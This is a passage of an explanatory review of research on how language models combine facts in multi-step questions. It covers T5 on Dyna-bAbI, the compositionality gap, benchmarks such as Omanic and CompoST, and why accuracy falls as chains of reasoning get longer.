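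T5 did better in the preprint than in these published results. Tamari and colleagues originally reported accuracies of 86.8%, 72.4% and 53.8% for one, two and three facts. Leaving out giving events changes these to 86.8%, about 80.5% and about 61.9%, so the fall shrinks from 33 points to 25. Tamari's doctoral thesis, *What's my model inside of?* (2023), reprints the lower, published scores. Both versions support the conclusion that novelty explains some of the fall, and that accuracy still drops with length without giving, the most troublesome event.

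The giving questions may not be a fair test, because the training data may not settle the right answer. The simulator only lets people hand things over when they are in the same place, so the stories do contain this pattern, but no training question rewarded T5 for learning it. However, T5 had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary English, in which people who hand each other things are nearly always together.

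### More questions or more varied ones?

If T5 failed because it had never practised the inference, extra practice should help. The *inject* data provide some by adding questions about where people and objects are to the original stories. The *diverse* data change the stories themselves. Accuracy on the mixed questions came out as follows, with the two-fact and three-fact scores for the original seven-task data calculated from the table above:

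| Training data | One fact | Two facts | Three or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks, original | 86.8% | 63.9% | 36.9% | 49.6% |
| Seven tasks, extra questions | 89.8% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 71.6% |
| Seven tasks, varied stories | 100% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Twelve tasks, original | not reported | not reported | not reported | 67.4% |
| Twelve tasks, extra questions | 92.5% | 85.3% | 67.7% | 72.2% |
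| Twelve tasks, varied stories | 99.0% | 96.3% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

On the twelve tasks, more than tripling the number of questions raised accuracy by only 5 points. The varied stories raised it by 17 points, although they had less than a quarter as many questions as the original data.

Tamari and colleagues describe the gain from extra questions as marginal. That fits the twelve-task result, but the revised figures imply a gain of 22 points on the seven tasks. A gain that large makes sense because the added questions are about where people are in stories that involve giving.

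T5 did better still after training on the varied stories. Unlike the original stories, these have a more even mix of question lengths, include questions about places in stories with giving, and are all about twenty sentences long. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences helped most. On the same 3,000 questions, T5's score fell by 50 points from one-fact to three-fact questions after the original training, but by 6 after the varied training. Because the questions were the same, much of the original fall must have come from gaps in T5's training.

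T5 made more errors on the twelve-task test. Its 81.2% score on questions needing three or more facts is an average, and it stayed below 70% on what the researchers call complex compositions.

The number of facts a question needs is also different from the length of its story, though the study shows how the two can be confused. After training on the varied stories, T5 correctly answered 98.7% of the two-fact questions in the original twelve tasks, but only 76.8% of those needing three or more facts. The combinations in these tasks weren't especially difficult, since T5 had answered nearly all the questions correctly after training on the original data.

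Tamari and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to story length. Some of the original stories are very long, averaging 52 sentences in task 3, while the varied training stories have about 20. A chart of accuracy by number of facts would have made the drop look like a failure of reasoning.

The mixed test avoids the problem because its stories are also about 20 sentences long. The researchers say they were studying combinations, not story length, and they removed 1,585 original training examples that were too long for T5 to take in at once.

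### Which combinations went wrong?

The heatmap by Tamari and colleagues shows where T5 still made errors on the twelve-task mix after the varied training. It has three panels, for questions that need up to two facts, exactly three, and four or more. It also has a column for each question type, which matters because the same facts can support several questions.

T5's accuracy was generally high on compositions it had seen in training. It was also close to perfect on nearly all questions that needed one or two facts, including many with novel compositions. When questions needed three or more facts, T5 did well on some novel compositions and failed badly on others, even when they needed the same number of facts.

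These uneven results look more like memorised generalisation than a general rule. They aren't proof, because some combinations may be harder than others for reasons unrelated to training, and a heatmap can't show how hard a novel combination would have been if it had been familiar.

The type of question made a large difference too. The model still did well on listing and counting questions, even with four or more facts and novel compositions. Tamari and colleagues suggest that a simple rule is enough to answer these. The stories always state explicitly when someone picks up, drops or hands over an object, so a model can count events without working out where anyone is.

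Yes–no questions were at the other extreme. On one class of them, accuracy was close to zero. The following facts come from a typical example:

1. John is either in the bedroom or the kitchen.
2. John drops the football.
3. Daniel is either in the school or the bedroom.
4. Daniel takes the football.

The question is whether John is in the bedroom. Daniel can pick up the football only where John dropped it, so the two are in the same room. The answer is "yes" because the bedroom is the only room on both lists.

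T5 always answered "maybe" to questions like this. In training, "maybe" was a typical answer to yes–no questions when the story used "either … or" about a person. For example, if John is in either the classroom or the playground, the correct answer to "Is John in the classroom?" is "maybe". The training data had no yes–no questions where someone's handling of an object narrowed the choice to one room.

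T5 was applying a learned pattern where that pattern no longer worked. This is the study's most direct evidence of memorisation, because the wrong answer shows which training examples it probably came from.

### One question in two forms

The yes–no questions allow a more controlled comparison. Tamari and colleagues took 446 of them from the mixed test, all with the correct answer "yes", and rewrote each as a question about where the person is. Someone who can answer "Where is Bill?" with "the bathroom" should also be able to answer "Is Bill in the bathroom?"

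T5 often answered related questions inconsistently. In one story, Bill picks up an apple that Jeff had dropped in the bathroom. T5 correctly named the bathroom when asked "Where is Bill?", but answered "maybe" to "Is Bill in the bathroom?" The researchers think an earlier sentence, which puts Bill "either in the hallway or the office", caused the error. A later sentence, which puts him in either the kitchen or the bathroom, seems at least as likely a cause because it names the room in the question.

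The results for all 446 pairs were:

| | "Where is X?" right | "Where is X?" wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Is X at L?" right | 209 | 4 |
| "Is X at L?" wrong | 145 | 88 |

T5 answered 79% of the "where" questions correctly and 48% of the yes–no ones. In 145 cases it named the correct room but failed to confirm it when asked yes or no, while the reverse happened only 4 times. Both versions of a question use the same story and supporting facts, so the number of facts can't explain the difference. A failure to find the facts can't explain it either, since T5 used them successfully in one version.

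The sample is biased because every correct answer was "yes", so a habit of answering "maybe" always led to errors. T5 may have done better or worse on questions whose answer is "no".

Tamari and colleagues concluded that T5 forms a different picture of the story depending on the question. They called this problem "inconsistent knowledge" in the preprint and sensitivity to phrasing in the published version. They contrast T5 with human readers, who are thought to keep track of who is where as they read, before they know the question. T5 may instead work out the right room in both cases and go wrong only when it has to turn the room into a "yes". The paired test can't separate these explanations, because it records only the final answers.

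### Was the test simply too hard?

Another possible explanation for the original scores is that a model like T5 cannot learn some of these patterns at all. To check this, the researchers used a method that *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed for tests on which models do surprisingly badly. After a model's normal fine-tuning, researchers fine-tune it a little more on a small number of examples of the difficult kind, then measure its accuracy on both the original test and the difficult one.

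Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If the model now does well on both tests, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model itself has a weakness. If the score on the original test drops, the two datasets probably conflict, perhaps because one contains a quirk the model can exploit.

They found all three in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "and true is true" to a sentence had caused errors, but training one of the models on 100 such examples closed more than 90% of the gap in accuracy. Misspelled words kept causing errors however many examples the models saw. On sentences with numbers, 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model but lowered its accuracy on the original test.

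After T5 had trained on the original tasks, Tamari and colleagues gave it extra examples of the mixed questions, separate from the test questions. With 500 examples of each question type, accuracy passed 90% on both the seven-task and twelve-task mixes. The twelve-task mix has six question types, so T5 saw about 3,000 extra examples, less than 3% of the original training data. Its accuracy was also higher than the 84.8% it reached with the varied stories, which still left out the special combinations.

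This shows that a model of T5's size and design can answer the mixed questions, so the original training data is the more likely cause of the low scores.

T5's improvement after training on the extra examples does not establish that it learned the rules. Those examples came from the same source as the test questions, so combinations that used to be novel were now in the training data, and a model that memorises fragments would have improved too. The sentences with numbers in the earlier study show how a test can be passed without the intended reasoning. About 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same correct answer. Three simple rules were enough to get more than 80% of the test right without any arithmetic. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) discusses a similar worry about question-answering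 models, that extra training of this kind may fit a model to the quirks of the difficult test.

### Does a toy test predict anything about real text?

The stories are so artificial that scores on them may not matter. To investigate, Tamari and colleagues compared twenty models' scores on the stories with their scores on SQuAD, a popular set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Ten of the models had first learned from large amounts of ordinary text. If a toy test measures something relevant, models that do well on it should also tend to do well on SQuAD.

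The original bAbI tasks failed this check. On task 2, for example, nearly every model scored 100%, and the correlation with SQuAD was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The seven-task mix had a correlation of 0.92 with SQuAD. Its rank correlation, which compares only the order in which the two tests rank the models, was 0.78, meaning that the tests agreed on the order of about 89% of model pairs.

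Part of that agreement arises because the ten models that had learned from ordinary text did much better on both tests, which alone would produce a high correlation. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.75 within that group and about 0.48 among the other models, though both figures are rough because each group has only nine or ten models. Scores on the mixed questions therefore predict fairly well which models will do well on SQuAD, but are less reliable for ranking models of the same kind.

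## Did the model lack a fact, or fail to combine facts it had?

T5's accuracy fell as questions needed more facts, but the scores don't show why it got a particular question wrong. If a model is asked when Ana's closest friend was born and gives the wrong year, it may not know that Ben is her closest friend, it may not know when Ben was born, or it may know both facts and fail to combine them. Teaching the model more facts would help if a fact is missing, but probably wouldn't help it combine facts it already has.

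Researchers separate these cases by testing each fact with its own question, such as "Who is Ana's closest friend?" and "When was Ben born?" A model's accuracy on these single-fact questions is called its component accuracy. If it answers both correctly but gets the long question wrong, it most likely failed to combine the facts. If it gets either single-fact question wrong, the missing fact may be enough to explain the error.

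A model can lack a fact that is in its prompt if it fails to find it there. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, studied systems that search for documents and then answer from them. In nearly half of the failures on individual steps, the search had found the right passage but the system didn't extract the needed fact from it.

### How missing facts add up

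A model's accuracy on long questions has two parts:

accuracy = *K* × *A*<sub>known</sub> + (1 − *K*) × *A*<sub>missing</sub>

*K* is the share of questions for which the model knows every fact, *A*<sub>known</sub> is its accuracy on those questions, and *A*<sub>missing</sub> is its accuracy on the rest.

If a question needs three facts and a model knows each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it knows all three only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. A model that never failed to combine facts would therefore score 73%, or about 77% if it guessed at random among six rooms whenever a fact was missing. A drop from 90% on single facts to 73% on three-fact questions is therefore no evidence of trouble with combining. If the same model scored only 50%, without any lucky guesses, it would be correctly answering 50/73 = 69% of the questions for which it knew all three facts, and failing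 to combine them in the other 31%.

The multiplication is valid only if the gaps in a model's knowledge are unrelated, but a model that doesn't know where an obscure person was born probably doesn't know whom they married either. With three facts at 90% each, *K* can range from 70%, if the gaps never overlap, to 90%, if they overlap completely. It is safer to ask the model for every fact in every question and count the questions for which it knows them all.

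Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer …?*, did this for three systems that are now of historical interest. They split 1,000 two-hop questions about Wikipedia paragraphs into their parts, with the paragraphs in the input. The results for one system, DecompRC, were:

| Parts answered correctly | Long question right | Long question wrong |
|---|---|---|
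| Both | 31.3% | 3.0% |
| First only | 7.2% | 18.6% |
| Second only | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| Neither | 5.5% | 11.9% |

DecompRC answered both parts correctly for 34.3% of the long questions, and it got the full answer right for 91% of those. It also got the full answer right for 48% of the others, which brought its total to 63.1%. Of its wrong full answers, 92% came with at least one wrong part, so errors on the parts could explain nearly all of them. They don't explain how it got so many full answers right without answering both parts correctly.

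### The compositionality gap

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed some questions even though they could answer each part. The researchers used the term "compositionality gap" for the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines the gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it all answers correctly, which equals 1 − *A*<sub>known</sub>. On four tasks, such as going from a book's title to its author's year of birth, the gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model tested and 39% for the largest. DecompRC's gap, calculated the same way, is 3.0/34.3, or 9%.

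Other researchers use the same name, or a similar one, for different calculations. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, calculate the share of wrongly answered long questions for which both parts were answered correctly, which is 8% for DecompRC. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, subtract accuracy on the long questions from the share with both parts right. That gives DecompRC a gap of minus 29 points, because it answered many long questions correctly without getting both parts right. Gaps from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

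The size of the gap also depends on the questions. AgentCoMa's questions combine common sense with arithmetic. One lists the tools in a garage, with the number of each, and asks how many items belong in a cabinet for electrical equipment. Answering it takes two steps, picking out the electrical tools and adding up their numbers. Across 61 models that wrote out their reasoning, the typical model solved both parts separately in nearly 75% of cases but solved only 42% of the combined questions. People with no special expertise solved both parts in 79% of cases and the combined question in 83%. On two older benchmarks that combine steps of a single type, the models had little or no gap, and most of their errors came from a part they couldn't answer.

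In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between solving the steps of a mathematics problem and solving the whole. A strong model split each of 354 problems into intermediate steps, and six other models tried the steps separately and then the whole problem. For 33–48% of the problems, a model solved every step it was tested on but never the whole, even when given a list of the steps and their correct answers. Removing problems with likely grading errors lowered this to 24–37%. The researchers had selected problems on which one of the six models showed such a gap, so these percentages don't apply to mathematics in general. They didn't test the last step separately, because its answer is the answer to the whole problem, so some of the failures may come from a last step that is hard in itself.

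Wrong answers can also help locate the failure. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop questions. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts but answered only about half of the combined questions correctly. They often gave the bridge entity as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country, which means they had completed the first hop but not the second.

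### Four-step questions with the parts attached

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark built for this kind of analysis. It has 967 test questions, which trained reviewers checked by hand, and 10,296 machine-written training questions. Each question takes four steps, at least one of them mathematical, and comes with each step as a separate question and answer.

In one example, the model must name a political party in the country of the author of *Candida*. The party was founded a certain number of years before 1968, and that number equals the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven people. The model must identify the author (Bernard Shaw) and his country (Ireland), calculate the number of committees (35), and find the party founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael). It chooses from four options for the whole question and for each step.

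Gu and colleagues tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, none of them fine-tuned on Omanic. Under direct prompting, which asks for an answer without written steps, three of them scored as follows:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 68.5% | 55.4% |
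| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% | 66.2% | 44.9% |

The researchers then grouped the questions by how many of the four steps a model got wrong. Even when every step was right, average accuracy on the whole question was only about 60%. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 points in this group but had almost no effect when three steps were wrong, so it seems to help models use facts they have but not supply facts they lack.

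Gu and colleagues also report that errors grow towards the end of the chain. A model got the fourth and last step wrong 33.0% of the time when it had to build on its own earlier answers, and 28.3% of the time when it was given the correct ones. Earlier mistakes therefore explain only about five percentage points of the error rate on that step.

The rest must come from the last step. The paper describes it as a bottleneck in combining facts, but it seems at least as likely that the last question is harder. In the example, the fourth step requires the model to subtract 35 from 1968 and then recall a party's founding date, so it is two steps. Accuracy in the table also stays about level for three steps and then drops by around 20 points, rather than declining steadily.

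### What fine-tuning on Omanic changed

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on the machine-written questions. Half of the training examples had answer options and half did not.

| Model | Four options | Exact answer without options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 25.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 53.6% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 40.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 57.6% | 19.4% |

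Qwen3-8B rose from chance level to more than half right on multiple-choice questions, but it hardly improved when it had to write the answer itself. Even a more lenient score for its written answers, which gives credit for partly matching words, rose only from 13.8 to 16.6. Much of its gain may therefore come from getting better at choosing among options. Its original multiple-choice score may also be too low, because the researchers discarded machine-written questions that at least two of four small models answered correctly, and Qwen3-8B was one of the four. When it wrote out its reasoning, the original model already scored 56.4%.

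Gu and colleagues measured entropy to find out whether fine-tuning taught facts or reasoning. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on one answer and high when it spreads the probability over several. With the correct earlier answers in the prompt, entropy rose from step to step in the original Qwen3-8B but fell in the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also helped more on the fourth step than on the first. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to use earlier answers.

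This evidence is indirect, because a model can be certain and wrong. A more direct test would group questions by the steps the model got wrong, both before and after fine-tuning, but this grouping is reported only for the commercial models. If accuracy rose on questions where the model got every step right, the model would have become better at combining facts.

### From smaller questions to larger ones

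*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) tests whether fine-tuned models can build large questions out of smaller ones by having them translate questions into queries for DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The facts are in the database, but the model must have learned how to express each link between people or things in the query language.

A question might ask who is both a parent of Malia Obama and married to Marian Shields Robinson's child. Two smaller questions together contain all of its links. One asks for the spouse of Marian Shields Robinson's child, and the other asks for the spouse of Michelle Obama who is also a parent of Malia. The depth of a question's pattern of links is the number of links in a chain, and the breadth is the number of chains that meet at the answer. The largest patterns have a depth and breadth of three, which makes nine links.

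The names "easy", "medium" and "hard" describe how much of each large pattern the training questions could cover. In the easy set, a training question could contain up to 75% of the links, in the medium set 50%, and in the hard set 25%. The researchers scored the results of each query with F1, which is 1 when a query returns exactly the right results and 0 when it returns none of them. The best fine-tuned model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

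| Set | Training questions | Test questions | Parts-to-whole score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Medium | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Hard | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The medium test score is 0.29 in one passage of the paper but 0.26 in its abstract and results table. Length alone probably doesn't explain the drop from easy to hard. The researchers sorted the questions not used for training by size, then used the smaller half for development and the larger half for the test. When training stops at 25% of the links, the remaining questions include many mid-sized ones. The hard test questions should therefore be no larger on average than the easy ones, but further from anything in training. Within the hard set, the fine-tuned model could handle a breadth of three, but it scored 0.01 when both depth and breadth were three.

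The last column shows whether a model that answers the parts also answers the whole. Schmidt and colleagues count a success when the model gets a question and all the smaller questions inside it right. They count a failure in two cases:

- The model gets the whole question right but at least one smaller question wrong, which suggests that it didn't build the answer from the parts.
- The model gets the whole question wrong, although the smaller questions it got right contain every link.

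A wrong answer doesn't count as a failure if the model lacked one of the links. The score is again F1, which here equals 2 × successes / (2 × successes + failures).

This test is stricter than the compositionality gap because it also penalises a model that answers the full question correctly but gets a smaller question within it wrong. It may be too strict, since a question with nine links contains many smaller questions, and a mistake on any of them turns a success into a failure. Many of the smaller questions were also in the training data, on which the model scored above 0.9, so it may have memorised those answers.

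Schmidt and colleagues also added up to ten relevant smaller questions, with their queries, to the prompt. The best score on the hard set rose from 0.09 to 0.51, achieved by Llama 3.3 without fine-tuning. Much of the original failure therefore came from pieces that the model couldn't recall when it needed them. But even with every piece in the prompt, no model scored above 0.57 on any of the three sets.

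### Parts that a model guessed

A correct answer to a single-fact question doesn't prove that the model knows the fact. In Omanic, a model that knows nothing about a step still gets it right a quarter of the time. If GPT-5.4 guessed at random whenever it didn't know a step, its scores on the four steps imply that it knew all four in only about 70% of the cases where it got all four right. A model that always combined the facts it knew, and guessed otherwise, would then score about 77% in those cases. The actual average is 60%, so guessing could explain more than half of the shortfall from 100%, but not all of it.

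Questions without options are harder to guess, but a model may still answer correctly in one wording and not in another. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore asked about each historical date in several wordings and counted it as known only if the model was consistently right. This excluded 15–44% of the questions that had passed the ordinary test of one correct answer per part. The ordinary test made failures to combine facts appear 2.5 to 9.8 points more common, because it included some failures caused by unreliable knowledge.

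With knowledge held steady in this way, the researchers could see what different kinds of fine-tuning did. They started from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained copies on the same questions about two or four dates, such as putting events in order. On four-date questions whose dates the model knew, the failure rates were:

| Training | Dates known | Failure to combine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 69.8% |
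| Correct answers only | 85.3% | 63.8% |
| Worked reasoning and answers | 85.8% | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 24.5% |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers cut the failures by about two thirds, while the model's knowledge of the dates hardly changed. Training the model to imitate worked reasoning didn't help. The failure rates are rough because only a few dozen questions passed the test of knowledge. The researchers also checked 251 failures across the study and found that 28% were problems of scoring or format, with largely correct reasoning.

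Lenient scoring can make the gap look larger in the same way. Wang and colleagues count a mathematical step as solved if a model gets it right at least once in eight tries. A model that gets each of three steps right only a quarter of the time would have a 73% chance of passing this test on all three, but would rarely get all three right in a single attempt. Wang and colleagues score the whole problem by the same rule, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

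Models also know different facts, so keeping only the questions whose parts a model answers correctly leaves a different set for each model. One model may look better at combining facts only because its remaining questions are easier. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing models only on questions whose parts every model answers correctly.

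### Right answers without the parts

A model can also answer a long question correctly by taking a shortcut. Tang and colleagues cite a question that asks what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. One system correctly answered 1999 but named the wrong film when asked to identify it. It could have found the year by looking for the band's name in the text, without working out which film the question meant.

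The three systems got at least one part wrong in 49.8–60.4% of the long questions they answered correctly. Some of these errors came from strict grading, which rejected answers such as "City of Angels" without the word "film" after it. With more lenient grading, the figures fall to 38–49%.

Shortcuts make models look better at combining facts than they are, so they distort the compositionality gap in the opposite direction from guessed parts. DecompRC still got nearly half of the long questions right when it had at least one part wrong. It could presumably use the same shortcuts when it knew the parts, so they may account for a good deal of its 91% accuracy on those questions.

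But a wrong answer to one part of a question doesn't always mean that the model took a shortcut. Meng and colleagues gave models two documents, sometimes in different languages, and kept only questions that the models couldn't answer without both. For questions in Chinese with documents in other languages, Google's Gemma 3 27B got the first part wrong in 33% of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly. To see what the model was using, they removed words from the documents and measured how much this lowered the probability of the right answer. The first document still accounted for at least a third of the total effect, so the model was using information from that document that it couldn't state when asked directly.

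When a model answers from facts stored in its weights, it can use a shortcut learned from training text that mentions the first and last entities together. A model that has often seen "Scarlett Johansson" near "United States" may name that country when asked where the Summer Olympics took place in the year she was born, without knowing the year. Yang and colleagues took the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used and searched a large public collection of training text for documents that mention both the celebrity and the answer. They found at least one for 85% of the questions.

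Researchers can remove questions that a model could answer without combining facts. *MuSiQue* (2021) describes a test that hides the answer to the first part and checks whether a model can still answer the second. If it can, the question doesn't need both steps. Yang and colleagues left out the person's name and discarded the question if the model still got it right. They also kept only questions whose person and answer never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents. Among two-hop questions whose parts the models knew, the share they answered in a single pass was about a third of what it was without these precautions.

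## Why does accuracy fall as a question needs more facts?

Even when a model knows every fact and takes no shortcuts, it usually does worse on longer questions. The simplest explanation is that every step is another chance to go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 95% per step, the chance of getting every step right is 77% for five steps, 60% for ten and 8% for fifty.

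*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies this formula to puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time. Five disks take 31 moves and seven take 127, so a model with a 5% error rate per move has a 20% chance of solving the five-disk puzzle and about a 0.1% chance of solving the seven-disk one.

### When the formula holds

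The chance of getting every step right is always a product:

P(all *n* steps right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × … × P(step *n* right, given all earlier steps right)

If every factor equals *p*, the product is *p<sup>n</sup>*. The formula therefore assumes only that the success rate stays constant as long as the model has made no mistake. The success rate after a mistake doesn't matter, because the chain has already failed.

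Researchers often make the stronger assumption that errors at different steps are independent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a product of this kind in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* and point out that it doesn't require independence.

A mistake often makes the next one more likely, but this doesn't imply that accuracy is lower than *p<sup>n</sup>*. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* and *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) both conclude that it does. If *p* is the success rate of a step when all earlier steps were correct, what happens after the first mistake doesn't affect the chance of a perfect chain. If *p* is the average success rate over all steps, clustered mistakes make a perfect chain more likely, because they fall in fewer chains. For example, a model that gets each of two steps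 right 90% of the time gets both right 81% of the time if its errors are independent, but 90% of the time if they always occur together.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how errors depended on the previous step in models that wrote out their steps. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. At those rates, about 3.3% of the steps in a long chain are wrong. A thirty-step chain would have a 39% chance of containing no errors, compared with 37% if errors occurred independently at 3.3%.

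Later steps can also look harder than they are because they depend on earlier answers. They follow a mistake more often, so their average error rate rises even if the error rate after correct earlier steps stays constant. Researchers can avoid this by giving the model the correct earlier answers, as Gu and colleagues did with Omanic.

A constant success rate per step is easy to check, because each extra step should multiply accuracy by the same factor. If the factor shrinks as questions get longer, the model is more likely to fail at later steps. If it grows, the test may mix easy and hard questions. Suppose a model's success rate per step is 99% on half the questions and 80% on the other half. Its accuracy is 51% at ten steps and still 41% at twenty, because it has failed most of the hard questions by the tenth step.

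### From five steps to fifty

Chapra and colleagues built their benchmark to measure the success rate per step. The prompt contains all the information, and the model must write out the result of every step. There are three tasks:

- **Grid:** the model rotates a three-by-three grid of numbers, swaps its corners and shifts its rows.
- **Symbols:** it tracks seven variables, each holding a different digit, through a series of shifts and sums.
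- **Alliances:** it follows ten agents who become allies or rivals one pair at a time, where each new relationship can imply others. At the end it must say how two of them stand.

The researchers ran 6,000 trials, testing five models at ten lengths from 5 to 50 steps, with 40 trials for each combination of model, task and length. They then estimated *p* for each model on each task.

The formula worked best for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the symbol task. Its estimated rate of 0.987 predicts 52% accuracy at fifty steps, and the model scored 55%. DeepSeek's estimated rate of 0.955 on the same task describes its results badly:

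| Steps | Claude, predicted | Claude, observed | DeepSeek, predicted | DeepSeek, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 97.5% | 79% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 88% | 90.0% | 63% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 77% | 67.5% | 40% | 52.5% |
| 30 | 68% | 57.5% | 25% | 35.0% |
| 40 | 59% | 57.5% | 16% | 17.5% |
| 50 | 52% | 55.0% | 10% | 12.5% |

Chapra and colleagues report that the formula explains more than 90% of the variance in accuracy on the grid and symbol tasks. That can't be true of DeepSeek on the symbol task, where a flat line at its average score of 31% would fit better than the formula's curve. DeepSeek may have misapplied the rules in some trials regardless of length, and the formula can only treat those failures as errors in individual steps.

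On the grid task, the curve for Claude overestimates accuracy on short chains and underestimates it on long ones. It predicts an average of 43% for chains of 5 to 20 steps, but Claude scored 26%. For chains of 25 to 50 steps, it predicts 8%, but Claude scored 13%. A mixture of easier and harder trials could produce this pattern.

Accuracy fell sharply for every model on the alliance task, and 1,953 of the 2,000 answers were wrong. The best score at five steps was 35%. At ten steps, Claude scored 5% and the other four models scored zero. Claude's estimated success rate of 0.863 per step would give 23% at ten steps, so its accuracy fell much faster than the formula predicts. The steps probably get harder as their number grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a new alliance can change more relationships when there are more of them.

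The researchers tested Claude again on fifteen-step alliance questions to try to rule out a problem with the prompt. It got none of 20 right with the ordinary prompt, and none when told to restate all the relationships after every step. It got 20% right with a prompt that marked each agent's position, so the prompt's wording had some effect.

Across the benchmark's three tasks, 14.5% of correct answers came after at least one wrong step. On the alliance task, the share was 56% for Claude and 62% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The final question in that task is about only one pair of agents, so it is fairly easy to guess correctly. Because the estimates of *p* come from final answers, they overstate how often the models got every step right.

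Newer models had already replaced the ones in this study when it appeared in June 2026. Chapra and colleagues say the study's main limitation is that they didn't test reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

Reasoning models can be far more reliable than ordinary models on simple chains of reasoning. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could work out which variables must be equal from a list of equalities. An ordinary model was wrong about 4% of the time when the answer needed one equality, 58% when it needed two and 85% when it needed three. If the chance of error had been the same for each equality, the last two figures would have been about 9% and 13%. The best reasoning models were wrong less than 1% of the time, although their error rate still rose with the length of the chain.

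Accuracy also falls with length for reasoning models on harder problems. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, tested 11 such models on problems that repeat the same operation between 1 and 30 times, and all 11 became less accurate as the repetitions increased. But when a prompt contained two unrelated mathematics questions, accuracy on the pair was often far from the product of the separate accuracies. Some of that discrepancy must be chance, because each model answered each question only eight times.

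### Do later steps get riskier?

Guo and colleagues tested models on puzzles that require rearranging a row of items through allowed moves. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten moves, 34% of those that needed thirty, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than fifty. If its success rate per move had stayed constant, it would have solved 47% at thirty moves and 29% at fifty.

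One proposed explanation is that the chance of a mistake at each step, if there have been none so far, rises by an estimated 0.1 percentage points per step. If it starts at about 1.9%, accuracy would be 78% after ten steps, 35% after thirty and 11% after fifty, which is close to GPT-4o's scores.

The growth in errors is better established than Guo and colleagues' explanation for it. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to determine which earlier words matter for the next one, and they suggest that attention spreads more thinly as the model's own reasoning gets longer. By their calculation, the spread they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and they attribute the rest to a related effect that they didn't measure. Fine-tuning on solutions of the ideal length raised accuracy by only 0.9 points.

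Other studies looked at where the first mistake occurs. If every step had the same error rate, the first mistake would be most likely at step one, because it can occur at a later step only if all the earlier steps are correct. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) examined the written mathematical reasoning of 14 models and found that first errors peaked at steps three to five. Errors were therefore less likely in the opening steps than in the ones that followed, perhaps because solutions often begin by restating the problem.

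*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes made their first wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi before move 50 with twelve disks, but made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks. A few such cases could be luck, since a first mistake can come at any point. If the pattern is general, the size of the whole puzzle affects the risk of a mistake on each move.

How much accuracy falls also depends on the training data. When T5 was trained on more varied stories, its accuracy on the Dyna-bAbI questions fell much less as questions needed more facts.

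### Joining facts in a single pass

Models in these studies mostly wrote out their steps. A model that answers in a single pass may not have a separate success rate for each step.

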